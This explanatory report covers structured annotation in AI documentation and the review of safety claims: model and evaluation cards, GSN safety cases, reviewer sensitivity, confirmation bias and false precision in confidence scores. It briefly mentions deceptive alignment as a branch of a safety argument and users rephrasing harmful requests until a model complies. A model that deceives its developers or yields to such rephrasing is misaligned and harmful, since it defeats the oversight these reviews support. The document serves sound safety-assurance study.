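# Structured annotation in AI documentation and the review of safety claims

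## Fields, tags and notations, and what reviewers do with them

Structured annotation is the practice of describing an AI system, or supporting a claim about it, with a fixed set of fields, tags or symbols (an annotation scheme) instead of free prose. Developers use annotation schemes in the short documents they publish with a model, in their longer arguments for releasing one, and in the notes programmers attach to code. A scheme may help a reviewer notice that a claim lacks support. It may also make a weak claim look carefully made, so that a reviewer who sees every field filled in questions the contents less.

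The stakes are highest for safety claims. A safety claim states that, under specified conditions, a system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a specified rate. For example, "With its safeguards on, the model will not help a novice make a pathogen" is a safety claim. "The model is safe" is too vague to count, since it names no harm or conditions and no reviewer could find evidence against it.

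### The documents and their reviewers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that developers would release with every trained model. The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper's worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments, and its main aim was for developers to report error rates separately for different groups of people. Developers of the large general-purpose models that came later also publish system cards, which are much longer and cover safeguards and pre-release safety tests as well as the model itself.

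A safety case is a claim that a system is safe enough for a given use, together with the argument and evidence for it. Engineers also call it an assurance case, a broader term that covers security and other properties. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. Feakins and colleagues argue that a system card already contains an implicit argument of this kind whenever a developer presents evidence that a model will not output weapons-related content. They object that in most work on frontier AI, a safety case is an argument for release that the developer assembles once the model exists, whereas engineers in older industries develop one from the start of a project until the system's retirement.

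Some current documents are close to being safety cases, though they aren't called that. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its argument on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims. Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, rests on four numbered sub-claims.

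Four groups of people read such documents critically, and they see different things. In-house safety staff have the most access but are the least independent. Anthropic's report has a section on review before internal deployment and another with a review by Claude.

Outside evaluators work under terms that vary from one job to the next, even within a single organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, the evaluators also had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether redactions affected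 their findings. The system card for the model Claude Mythos 5.2 presents the outside evaluation as a summary that METR (2026) drafted, Anthropic reviewed and could edit, and METR then approved. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it uses outsiders because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows more to a few evaluators, who now include a METR team with employee-like access. Differences in access this large could easily outweigh any effect of a document's format on how well people review it.

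Regulators in several industries, including nuclear power, defence, aviation and rail, review safety cases as a condition of certification (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019, *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*). A customer that builds a product on another company's model would benefit from a safety case for that model, but frontier developers do not make these available (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*).

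### One claim in four forms

An invented example shows what each kind of annotation adds. A developer sends a model 500 harmful biology requests, and the model refuses 496 of them. In prose, the developer might write, "In our testing the model refused 496 of 500 harmful biology requests, so we expect it to refuse nearly all such requests from the public." The sentence contains a test result and a safety claim, and its only argument for getting from one to the other is the word "so".

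A standardised field is a named slot that every document of a kind must fill. In fields, the same material looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test set | Harmful biology requests, written in-house |
| Sample size | 500 |
| Result | 496 refusals (99.2%) |
| Evaluator | The developer's own safety team |

The test set and evaluator fields make it clear that the developer both wrote the questions and marked the answers, which was vague in the prose. But the inference that the prose marked with "so" is missing. There is no field for what the result implies about public use, or for its statistical uncertainty, and a reader who takes 99.2% as a forecast has to supply the argument for that themselves.

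*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme of this type, the evaluation card, partly because the original model card has no dedicated place for safety tests. The template has fields for the benchmark, the metric, the score and the prompting method, and for the name of any third party that assessed a risk. A field may still lack an answer, as in the paper's sample card for one open model, where a safety score of 80.6 appears next to a metric field marked "N.A".

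A typed tag is a label from a closed list that marks what kind of thing a statement is. With three tags, the developer would have to break the sentence up:

- *Measured:* the model refused 496 of the 500 requests in the test.
- *Assumed:* the 500 requests resemble those that people with harmful aims would send.
- *Inferred:* the model will refuse nearly all harmful biology requests from the public.

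The assumption was missing from both the prose and the fields. Having to label the last statement "inferred" exposes it, because the writer then has some reason to ask what the inference needs. But the writer can still skip that question or label a guess "measured".

The same holds for the tags that safety engineers use. Wei and colleagues explain the six tags allowed by the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an industry standard for storing safety cases as data that software can process. A claim can be asserted (made with supporting evidence), in need of support, assumed, axiomatic, defeated by counter-evidence, or cited from elsewhere. Whoever writes the safety case chooses the tag, but "asserted" is the default, so a claim they never classified looks the same as one with evidence.

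A domain-specific notation is a language or type of diagram made for one task. The best known for safety cases is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at York developed it in the early 1990s because safety arguments in prose were unclear and hard to follow, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintains its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

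In GSN, the refusal example becomes a small tree. The rectangle at the top contains a goal, GSN's word for a claim: "The model refuses nearly all harmful biology requests from the public." An arrow with a solid head, the SupportedBy link, runs down to a parallelogram containing the strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it: "Argument from refusals in testing to refusals in public use." Two more solid arrows lead from the strategy to lesser goals. The first is "The model refused at least 99% of the test requests". The circle below it is the solution, which refers the reader to the evidence, here the log of the 500 replies. The second is "The graders counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no usable help". A hollow diamond on its lower edge shows that the author has left this claim undeveloped.

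Arrows with hollow heads, called InContextOf links, attach the information a reader needs to interpret the argument. A context element gives the model version and the safeguards in force. An oval marked A holds the assumption that the test requests resemble real ones, and an oval marked J holds a justification, such as the developer's reason for testing refusals. Feakins and colleagues draw a much larger tree like this for a frontier model. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its branches cover deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and weapons-related capabilities.

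An arrow in GSN records that the author believes one thing supports another. SCSC states that using the notation "does not establish the truth" of the argument. All four forms use the same evidence, a log of 500 replies.

### The same devices in code

Programmers have annotated their work in this way for decades. Suppose the developer's test software includes a function that turns counts into a refusal rate. Its documentation might run:

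```
refusal_rate(refused, total)
  refused: integer   number of requests the model refused
  total:   integer   number of requests in the test
  Precondition: refused lies between 0 and total
  Raises: ZeroDivisionError if total is 0
```

The parameter type "integer" restricts what a caller may pass in, and many programming tools can reject a wrong type before the program runs. The exception tag "Raises" names the error that the function will produce in a given situation. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. If the function doesn't check it and a caller passes in 510 refusals out of 500, the function will return 102%.

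Code reviewers have an advantage over safety case reviewers because they can test many of these annotations directly. They can call the function with a total of zero and see within seconds whether the exception tag is right. Safety case reviewers have no comparable test for the claim that "the 500 requests resemble real ones". However, a programmer may change the function without updating its description, which will look as authoritative as before.

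### From reading to judging

SCSC describes the review of GSN arguments as a series of increasingly difficult steps. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, which can take so much digging in a long prose document that the standard likens it to "industrial archaeology". The reviewer then checks the argument's form, such as whether any claim lacks support or depends on itself. Software can do some of these checks. Next, the reviewer asks whether the author has explained each step of the argument well enough for anyone to assess it.

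The reviewer attacks the argument only after that. In the refusal example, this means asking whether 500 requests cover the ways people phrase such questions, or whether the developer tested the version it is about to release. The reviewer must also audit the evidence, here by opening the log and counting the refusals. According to SCSC, a clear notation should make the opening step quick. Attacking the argument still takes knowledge of biology and of how people misuse models, which a diagram does not supply. A format could therefore save reviewers a good deal of time without improving their verdicts.

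### Measuring review accuracy

Review accuracy is how well a reviewer separates supported claims from unsupported ones, judged against a known answer. A reviewer who rejects a true but badly supported claim has judged it correctly. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the risk in question was very low, based on evidence that had since appeared elsewhere, but found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish this.

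Two numbers describe the performance. The hit rate is the share of flawed claims that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the reviewer flags by mistake. Take an invented set of 100 safety claims, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound, and a reviewer who reads them in plain prose and then, in comparable sets, in two structured formats:

| Format | Flawed claims flagged (of 20) | Sound claims flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
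|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Format A | 14 | 8 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Format B | 14 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 1.20 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is a measure of sensitivity that psychologists use for tasks of this kind. It assumes that every claim strikes the reviewer as more or less doubtful, that flawed claims strike the reviewer as more doubtful on average, and that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

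d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. For plain prose, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so the score is 1.28. A reviewer who flags claims at random scores 0.

Format A is a real improvement because the reviewer catches four more flawed claims without raising more false alarms. Format B yields the same 14 catches, so the two formats would look equal in a study that counted only the flaws found. But Format B has only made the reviewer more suspicious. A reviewer with the original sensitivity of 1.28 who lowered the threshold until they flagged 25% of sound claims would catch about 73% of the flawed ones, slightly more than with Format B. Extra suspicion may still be worth having where a missed flaw could lead to deaths and a false alarm wastes an afternoon, but a developer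 could get it without a new format by telling reviewers to be stricter.

The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for the two rates. A reviewer who flagged nothing would judge 80 of the 100 claims correctly, and the careful reader of plain prose judges only 82 correctly.

Studies of documentation often measure things other than reviewers' sensitivity. Completeness is the share of required fields that a writer has filled in, so the four-field table above would score 100% even if the log held only 450 refusals. Agreement between reviewers is easy to mistake for accuracy, but two people who both take the 99.2% at face value agree perfectly whether or not it is correct. Speed affects what reviews cost, but it is a poor guide to their quality unless the hit and false-alarm rates hold steady. Confidence is a reviewer's own estimate of being right, and preference is how much a reviewer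 likes one format over another. Both could rise with tidy presentation while sensitivity stays flat or falls.

These substitutes are popular because computing a hit rate requires already knowing which 20 claims are flawed. Experimenters can plant the flaws themselves, but a reviewer reading a newly published system card has no list of its flawed claims.

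## Which errors a structured format can expose in theory

An annotation scheme can improve review accuracy only if it makes flawed claims look different from sound ones. A blank field stands out, but a test that measured the wrong thing is no easier to spot in a table or diagram than in prose, and only a reviewer who understands the subject will notice it. Safety engineers disagree about how many errors in real safety arguments a format could expose, and they have little evidence.

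### What fields, tags and diagrams can reveal

Standardised fields expose omissions. If a developer reports a refusal rate in prose without its statistical uncertainty, readers will notice only if they think of the topic themselves. If a template has a field for statistical uncertainty and the developer leaves it blank, they can see that the information is missing. However, the developer can fill the field with a sentence that doesn't state the uncertainty, such as "We chose the test requests carefully". A program that checks for blank fields will accept this entry, and a hurried reviewer may too.

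Fixed positions also make documents quicker to search and compare. A customer choosing between five models can go straight to the refusal rate on each model card. But the customer then compares the models only on the topics the template's designers thought of. If a long conversation can get one model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and the template has no field for long conversations, the five cards may not show the difference.

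Software can search annotations if they follow a strict syntax. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, the safety researcher Patrick Graydon (2015) describes a 2014 proposal by Denney, Naylor and Pai for engineers to attach typed metadata to each node (box) of a GSN diagram. Each annotation has an attribute name and parameters, which can be text, whole numbers or items from a closed list, such as "aileron, elevator, flaps" for aircraft parts. An engineer could then display only the hazards whose likelihood is remote and whose severity is catastrophic.

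According to *Automated Assurance Cases Why and How*, a presentation on tools of this kind, the software answers a query with a reduced diagram in which all the nodes that do not match are folded into placeholders. This saves reading, but a wrong tag can hide an error. If an engineer has tagged a catastrophic hazard as minor, a query for catastrophic hazards hides its node, along with the description that might have alerted a reader of the full diagram to the mistake. Denney, Naylor and Pai supported their proposal with an example query, which shows that the idea is feasible. As Graydon points out, the example does not show that such queries are enough of an improvement over a plain text search to justify the work of tagging.

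A wrong tag is hard to catch because the author of the document usually assigns it. Recording who endorses each judgement is a partial remedy. John Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) translates part of a small safety argument into formal logic and requires someone to declare each document adequate before it counts as evidence. The declaration is written `good_doc(hazard_doc)`, and variants of it can record the developer's approval separately from the reviewer's. A reader can then see if, for example, only the developer has approved the hazard analysis, but cannot tell from the declaration whether the approval was careful.

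Diagrams help readers see which evidence the author offers for each claim. Kelly (2003), who wrote one of the first specifications of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), presents it as a way to improve the structure, rigour and clarity of safety arguments. If a goal has nothing beneath it and no diamond to mark it as undeveloped, a reader can see that the author forgot to support it. The diagram doesn't show whether the support is sufficient, because an arrow from a claim about millions of users to a log of 500 replies looks the same as an arrow to a log of five million.

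Readers may also disagree about what a diagram asserts. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, examined GSN's context element, using an example from the 2011 edition of the GSN standard. The goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", and the context element attached to it is "Control System Definition". An author might mean any of these things:

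- The system in operation matches the definition. This is a claim, and if it is false, the argument fails.
- The definition identifies the system that the argument is about. This clarifies a term and cannot be true or false.
- The reader can look up details in the definition. Its effect on the argument is unclear, since the reader might look up anything.

Graydon rules out reading context as a claim, because under the standard authors should not use context to support a goal's validity. But he found that researchers who had proposed a newer way of structuring GSN arguments treated context as something that had to be true. In the refusal example, the context element lists the safeguards in force. A reviewer will check that the released model has those safeguards if they read the element as a claim, but not if they read it as a label. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of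 Assurance Cases*, also considered the meaning of context elements poorly defined and noted that it was still under debate. Graydon's evidence is a close reading of definitions and examples, so it does not show how often reviewers misunderstand each other.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

Philosophers divide bad arguments into formal and informal fallacies, and software can find only the formal ones. A formal fallacy is an error in an argument's form, which stays visible even if meaningless symbols replace all the terms. Consider "If the safeguards work, the model will refuse. The model refused. Therefore, the safeguards work." Its form is "If P, then Q. Q. Therefore, P", which is invalid whatever P and Q stand for. In this example, the model might have a fault that makes it refuse everything. People can find an informal fallacy only if they know what the terms mean.

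Graydon illustrates the limits of machine checking with a proof about a fictional company, the Desert Bank. He wrote it in Prolog, a programming language for logic. In English, the premises are:

1. The Desert Bank is a bank.
2. A bank is adjacent to a river.
3. If X is a Z, and Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y.

Prolog substitutes "the Desert Bank" for X, "bank" for Z and "river" for Y in the third premise. The other two premises then meet its conditions, so Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. Each premise is true on some reading and the form is valid, but "bank" means a financial company in the first premise and the side of a river in the second. Prolog cannot detect the change in meaning because it treats "bank" as a string of characters, which is the same in both premises.

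The word "refusal" could cause the same trouble in a safety case. Graders might count every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, while in the safety claim the word means a reply that gives no usable help. A logic checker would pass the argument even if the model often apologised and then answered. If the format required the graders' definition, a human reviewer who compared it with the claim would have a better chance of catching the mismatch.

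### The case for checking arguments by machine

Rushby argues for mechanical checking partly because real safety cases are so large. He doubts that a human reviewer would reliably notice if someone slightly altered a sound case and made it unsound. In his own work, theorem provers (programs that construct or check proofs) repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered "cast iron".

Rushby would keep human reviewers. Engineers would translate into logic only the parts of an argument that suit it, and experts could spend the time saved on the evidence and assumptions. When Rushby ran his small example through a prover, it listed the human judgements on which the conclusion depended, such as that the analysts had identified every hazard. A reviewer of a long prose document would have to compile this list by hand, so the structure is useful even when no fallacy is found. Reviewers could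 also change an assumption to see whether the proof still worked.

Rushby acknowledged that the value of checking depends on whether unsound logic is a significant danger in real safety cases, and he did not know if it was. He said the most important future task was to run experiments on whether formalisation helps people develop and assess safety cases.

Five years later, Graydon found that the experiments had still not been done. He searched four digital libraries for work on formal safety and security arguments and selected twenty papers. Six of them stated or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in an argument's conclusions. None of the twenty offered substantial evidence of any benefit, and only Rushby explicitly treated the benefit as a hypothesis to be tested. Graydon may have missed some papers, because he made the selection alone and looked at no more than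 the first sixty results of any search.

Only one of the papers tried to show that real arguments contain the errors a machine could catch. It relied on Greenwell and colleagues' review of three safety arguments. Graydon re-examined the 45 fallacies they had reported and found that none was strictly formal. The table gives his breakdown, with invented examples of how each kind might appear in the refusal argument.

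| Fallacy | Number found | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The model scores well in biology exams, so it will refuse harmful requests. |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | "Novice" could mean someone without a biology degree or someone without laboratory training. |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The developer leaves out a test in which users rephrased requests until the model complied. |
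| Red herring | 5 | The argument cites the size of the company's safety team. |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | The model refused requests in English, so it will refuse them in every language. |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The model refused to explain a method, so it does not know the method. |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | Each reply is harmless alone, so a long series of replies is harmless. |

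A logic checker could accept all of these errors. If a developer enters "high exam scores imply refusals" as a rule, the checker will apply it. Template fields could expose some of the errors. A field for the languages tested would expose the hasty generalisation, and a field for failed tests would force a developer to report the failure, leave the field blank or lie. Using the wrong reasons, by far the largest group, is harder to prevent with a template, because the reader has to know what would count as a good reason.

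The 45 cases are weak evidence that formal fallacies are rare, though, because human readers found them and Rushby was worried about errors that human readers overlook. Graydon acknowledged that nobody knew how good reviewers were at spotting formal fallacies. He suggested asking one group of volunteers to look for informal fallacies only and another to look for both kinds, then comparing their times and counting the formal fallacies they missed. He also wanted to measure how well readers from different professions understood formalised arguments, since a notation that managers and mechanical engineers can't read might cause more errors than it prevents.

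### The dispute over confirmation bias

An argument can have a valid form and no blank fields and still rest on one-sided evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, became the best-known critic of safety cases with *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is that they invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect the rest. In the slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

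Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, that reviewers have the same bias as writers. They also cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and she asks whether they simply accept arguments that sound good. If she is right, a clear diagram could make the problem worse, because it leads the reviewer from each claim to the evidence the author chose and shows counter-evidence only if the author included it.

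Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator decides what companies must do. In another message in the thread, Leveson argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because the company does not select what to tell the regulator. This is a reason to prefer fixed fields to free argument, at least when someone other than the developer writes the template. But it overstates the protection, because a developer who must fill in a field for failed tests still decides which tests to run and what counts as failing. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) asked in the same thread why the engineers who check civil aircraft for compliance don't suffer badly from the bias too, if it is such a big problem.

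In their reply in *Safety Cases*, the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that the lack of good evidence does not show safety cases to be ineffective, since few other safety activities have good evidence behind them either.

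Habli and colleagues also suggest that the value of a rigorous argument depends on the system. Such an argument might make little difference for the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner, a familiar problem, but reduce incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Too much mathematical notation could backfire by hiding uncertainties that are hard to formalise. These are hypotheses, and even the study Habli and colleagues outline would not measure review accuracy directly. It would compare a GSN safety case with a hazard table and free-text documentation by counting software-related safety events over five years.

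Another reply is that strong enough reviewers can counteract the bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011), Wilkinson, who had worked on offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, agrees with Leveson about the bias and says that this is why both countries rely on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He also objects that she gave no source for her statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

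Leveson doubts that the United States could afford such a regulator. By her figures, the United States had about 60 offshore inspectors for 3,500 installations, while Britain had roughly one per rig. Much of the disagreement is therefore about staffing, which no format can fix. Rushby reports an experienced practitioner's related fear that reviewers in places without a strong safety culture would probe minor details to show diligence and then accept almost any safety case.

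In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice and argues that a better process will help more than new notations. In his process, the writer looks for challenges after adding each layer of argument. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the model helping a member of the public with a harmful request. An undercutting challenge, such as the discovery that one employee wrote all 500 test requests from a single template, weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump, which shows how to apply it but not whether it reduces bias.

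### Why completeness scores reward filling fields

Completeness is tempting to score because it is among the simplest metrics a program can compute. Safety case software already produces various metrics. In *AdvoCATE*, Denney, Pai and Pohl hope these will give assessors a transparent, quantitative basis for their work.

If a template has ten required fields and a developer has real evidence for only seven, leaving the other three blank gives the document a score of 70%. The developer can add ten points by running a missing test, which takes three weeks, or by writing "We monitor this risk continuously", which takes a minute. A developer under pressure therefore has a strong incentive to write the sentence. A competitor with the same evidence who honestly leaves the fields blank will rank lower.

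The score also removes information that reviewers could have used. Suppose 20 of 100 safety claims are flawed, and the evidence field is blank for 12 of the flawed claims and 4 of the sound ones. A reviewer who flagged every blank would have a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of 1.90, without reading any entries. Once developers fill every field to improve their scores, reviewers can no longer find any flawed claims by flagging blanks.

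More elaborate scores can have the same defect. Graydon notes that if software calculates confidence in an argument, a writer can raise the result by adding an irrelevant premise and a rule that makes it count. Organisations can also reward paperwork without using a score. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend most of their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Its example is the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report criticised a "culture of paper safety".

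A scoring system could give developers credit for writing "not tested", which would remove the penalty for honesty. It could also require experts to compare a random sample of entries with the underlying evidence, but they would need access to that evidence and time to read it.

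## False precision in scores, ratings and exact figures

A developer can fill in every field honestly and still mislead reviewers through false precision, which means giving a number, rating or category that is more exact than the evidence supports. In the refusal example, the result field contains "496 refusals (99.2%)". That figure is exact for this one test, but as an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests in general, its last digit means very little, because one more failure would have made it 99.0%.

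### What 496 out of 500 can support

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. For 496 refusals in 500 requests, the exact 95% interval runs from about 98.0% to 99.8%. "Exact" means that the method uses the probabilities of the possible counts rather than a bell-curve approximation. A model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring 496 or more if its true refusal rate were at the lower end of the interval, and the same chance of scoring 496 or fewer if its rate were at the upper end.

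The interval looks narrow because it is expressed as a refusal rate. The safety claim is about failures, and the same interval allows for about 2 to 20 failures per thousand requests. If the public sent a million requests like those in the test, the model might comply with anywhere from 2,200 to 20,400 of them.

Small differences between models are even less reliable. Suppose a competitor's model card reports 492 refusals out of 500, or 98.4%, which means eight failures compared with the first model's four. If the two models were equally likely to fail, their 12 failures would still split at least this unevenly nearly 40% of the time, so these figures give a customer little reason to rank the first model higher.

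A perfect score needs the same care. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of handling 100 requests without failing (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). After 100 requests without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore just under 3%, while the top of a two-sided 95% interval would be 3.6%. The rule of three approximates the one-sided limit as 3/n after n tests without a failure. To support a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

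These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If the developer wrote 50 requests and reworded each to make ten versions, versions of the same request would tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation within groups. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 500 requests provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. One failure in 91 would give an interval with a lower bound of 94%.

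An interval covers only requests like those tested. Suppose a tenth of real harmful requests come at the end of long conversations, which the test left out, and the model refuses only 80% of these. If it refuses 99.2% of the rest, its overall rate is 0.9 × 99.2% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.3%, which is below the bottom of the interval. More tests of the same kind would narrow the interval around 99.2%, leaving the true rate even further outside it.

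### Arithmetic on unmeasured confidence

A safety case usually needs many claims to be true at once. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and a reviewer has 95% confidence in each, the reviewer's confidence in all ten should be about 60% (0.95^10). At 90% each, it should be about 35%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like "The graders counted only real refusals" is 90% or 95%, yet that choice decides whether the conclusion is rated probably true or probably false.

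The assumption of independence matters as much as the inputs. If each of the ten claims has a confidence of 0.95, joint confidence can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the claims are either all true or all false, and 1 − (10 × 0.05), or 0.50, if no two of them could be false at the same time.

Claims are often reliable or unreliable together because the same people or equipment produced the evidence for them. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) built an example safety case for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had approved each one. Their program flagged that "Jane Green" had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Hobbs and colleagues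 warn that software can combine guesses such as "about 80%" and "about 70%" into a spurious 73.3662625%, but their own 67.68% is a milder case of the same problem. They say that they treat the inputs as starting points and look only at ratios, to find where an argument is brittle, but "a fall of about two thirds" would have been precise enough for that.

The inputs usually come from expert judgement, and experts can differ widely. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated the failure probability of the same system, then revised their estimates after hearing each other's views. Three remained doubters and gave very high failure rates. The average estimates of the other nine still spanned two or three orders of magnitude.

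Some methods convert words into numbers. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, by Denney, Pai and Habli, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and labels the top one, from 0.8 up, "very high". Ten independent claims with that rating could have a joint confidence anywhere from 0.11 to 1. The paper's example concerns software that calculates an aircraft's angle of attack. Confidence that the calculation is correct is the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof that the software follows it. A perfect proof and a worthless specification would average 0.5, even though software that follows a wrong specification will calculate the wrong thing.

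### The NASA review and the replies to it

More sophisticated mathematics can hide a fatal weakness, just as averaging can. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, altered it, and checked whether the result changed sensibly. Nine methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example did not suit the exercise.

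In one example, the method gave 89.460% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that the analysts had identified every hazard. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.404%. By this calculation, someone who almost completely distrusted the list of hazards should still be 86% confident that the system was safe, so even the first of the result's five digits is wrong.

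Another method scored how sufficient the evidence was for each claim. Graydon and Holloway tested it on an argument with 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.801. When they made the evidence on one hazard strongly unfavourable, cutting that evidence's score from 0.80 to 0.05, the top claim's score fell only to 0.765. When they also relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, it fell to 0.079, although the relabelling changed neither the system nor the evidence about its behaviour. The way the analysts counted hazards affected the score far more than evidence that one hazard was probably not under control.

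The methods' proposers had offered little evidence that the methods were accurate. In a survey about one method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey didn't measure accuracy. For another method, 31 master's students judged the same arguments twice. On a five-point scale, their second answers typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the method's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. However, the proposers had tuned the method on the same data, and nobody knew whether the students' answers were right.

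Graydon and Holloway chose extreme cases, so their review does not show how often the methods would mislead reviewers in ordinary use. They accept that an imperfect method could still be better on average than unaided judgement, but say only controlled experiments or historical studies could show this.

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) presents a method designed to avoid these failures. It calculates a lower limit on belief in the conclusion by counting only the case in which every premise is true, so good evidence on 19 hazards cannot make up for missing evidence on the twentieth. In a test with 20 hazards, belief in the top claim was 0.56 with all the evidence and 0.057 when the evidence on one hazard was missing. With only two hazards, missing evidence on one lowered belief from 0.81 to 0.08, so the verdict no longer depended much on how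 many hazards the analysts counted.

This is an improvement, but the inputs are still partly guesswork. Nešić and colleagues set their confidence in review, testing and formal verification at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, choosing values that would give a starting result similar to the one in the NASA review. They also compared two versions of the 20-hazard argument, translating "very high" quality evidence as 0.99 and "high" as 0.90. Belief was 0.60 when the evidence was "very high" for 13 hazards and "high" for one, and 0.19 when these numbers were reversed. If they had translated "high" as 0.95, the second result would have been about 0.38, roughly double. They do not say how much belief is enough to accept a system. They expect the threshold to vary with the system's complexity, because belief falls as the number of uncertain claims grows.

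Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give probability a smaller role. Reviewers first decide whether an argument is sound, which is a yes-or-no judgement about whether the evidence is weighty enough and each step follows. They calculate a probability only for arguments that pass. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the earlier methods failed because a single number had to measure both soundness and confidence. (They write that all twelve methods gave implausible results, but the NASA review found this for nine.)

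Bloomfield and Rushby offer two formulas for combining confidence in subclaims, and call neither correct. One multiplies the confidence values, and the other subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. For a claim that rests on five subclaims and a sixth claim justifying the reasoning, all at 0.90, the formulas give 0.53 and 0.40. The results quickly become absurd in large arguments. If every claim rests on four others and the lowest claims are each at 0.99, multiplying gives the top claim 0.07 after four levels. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such calculations severely underestimate safety, since modern aircraft have good safety records. They use the numbers to find weak parts of an argument and compare alternatives, and leave the final verdict to human judgement. They had not yet tried their approach on the NASA examples when they wrote.

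Some targets are more exact than any realistic evidence could support. US and European guidance for certifying aircraft gives a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby say that without such testing, the level of confidence needed would be "completely implausible". They point out that the guidance describes the figure as an aid to engineering judgement.

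### Categories that put risks in the wrong order

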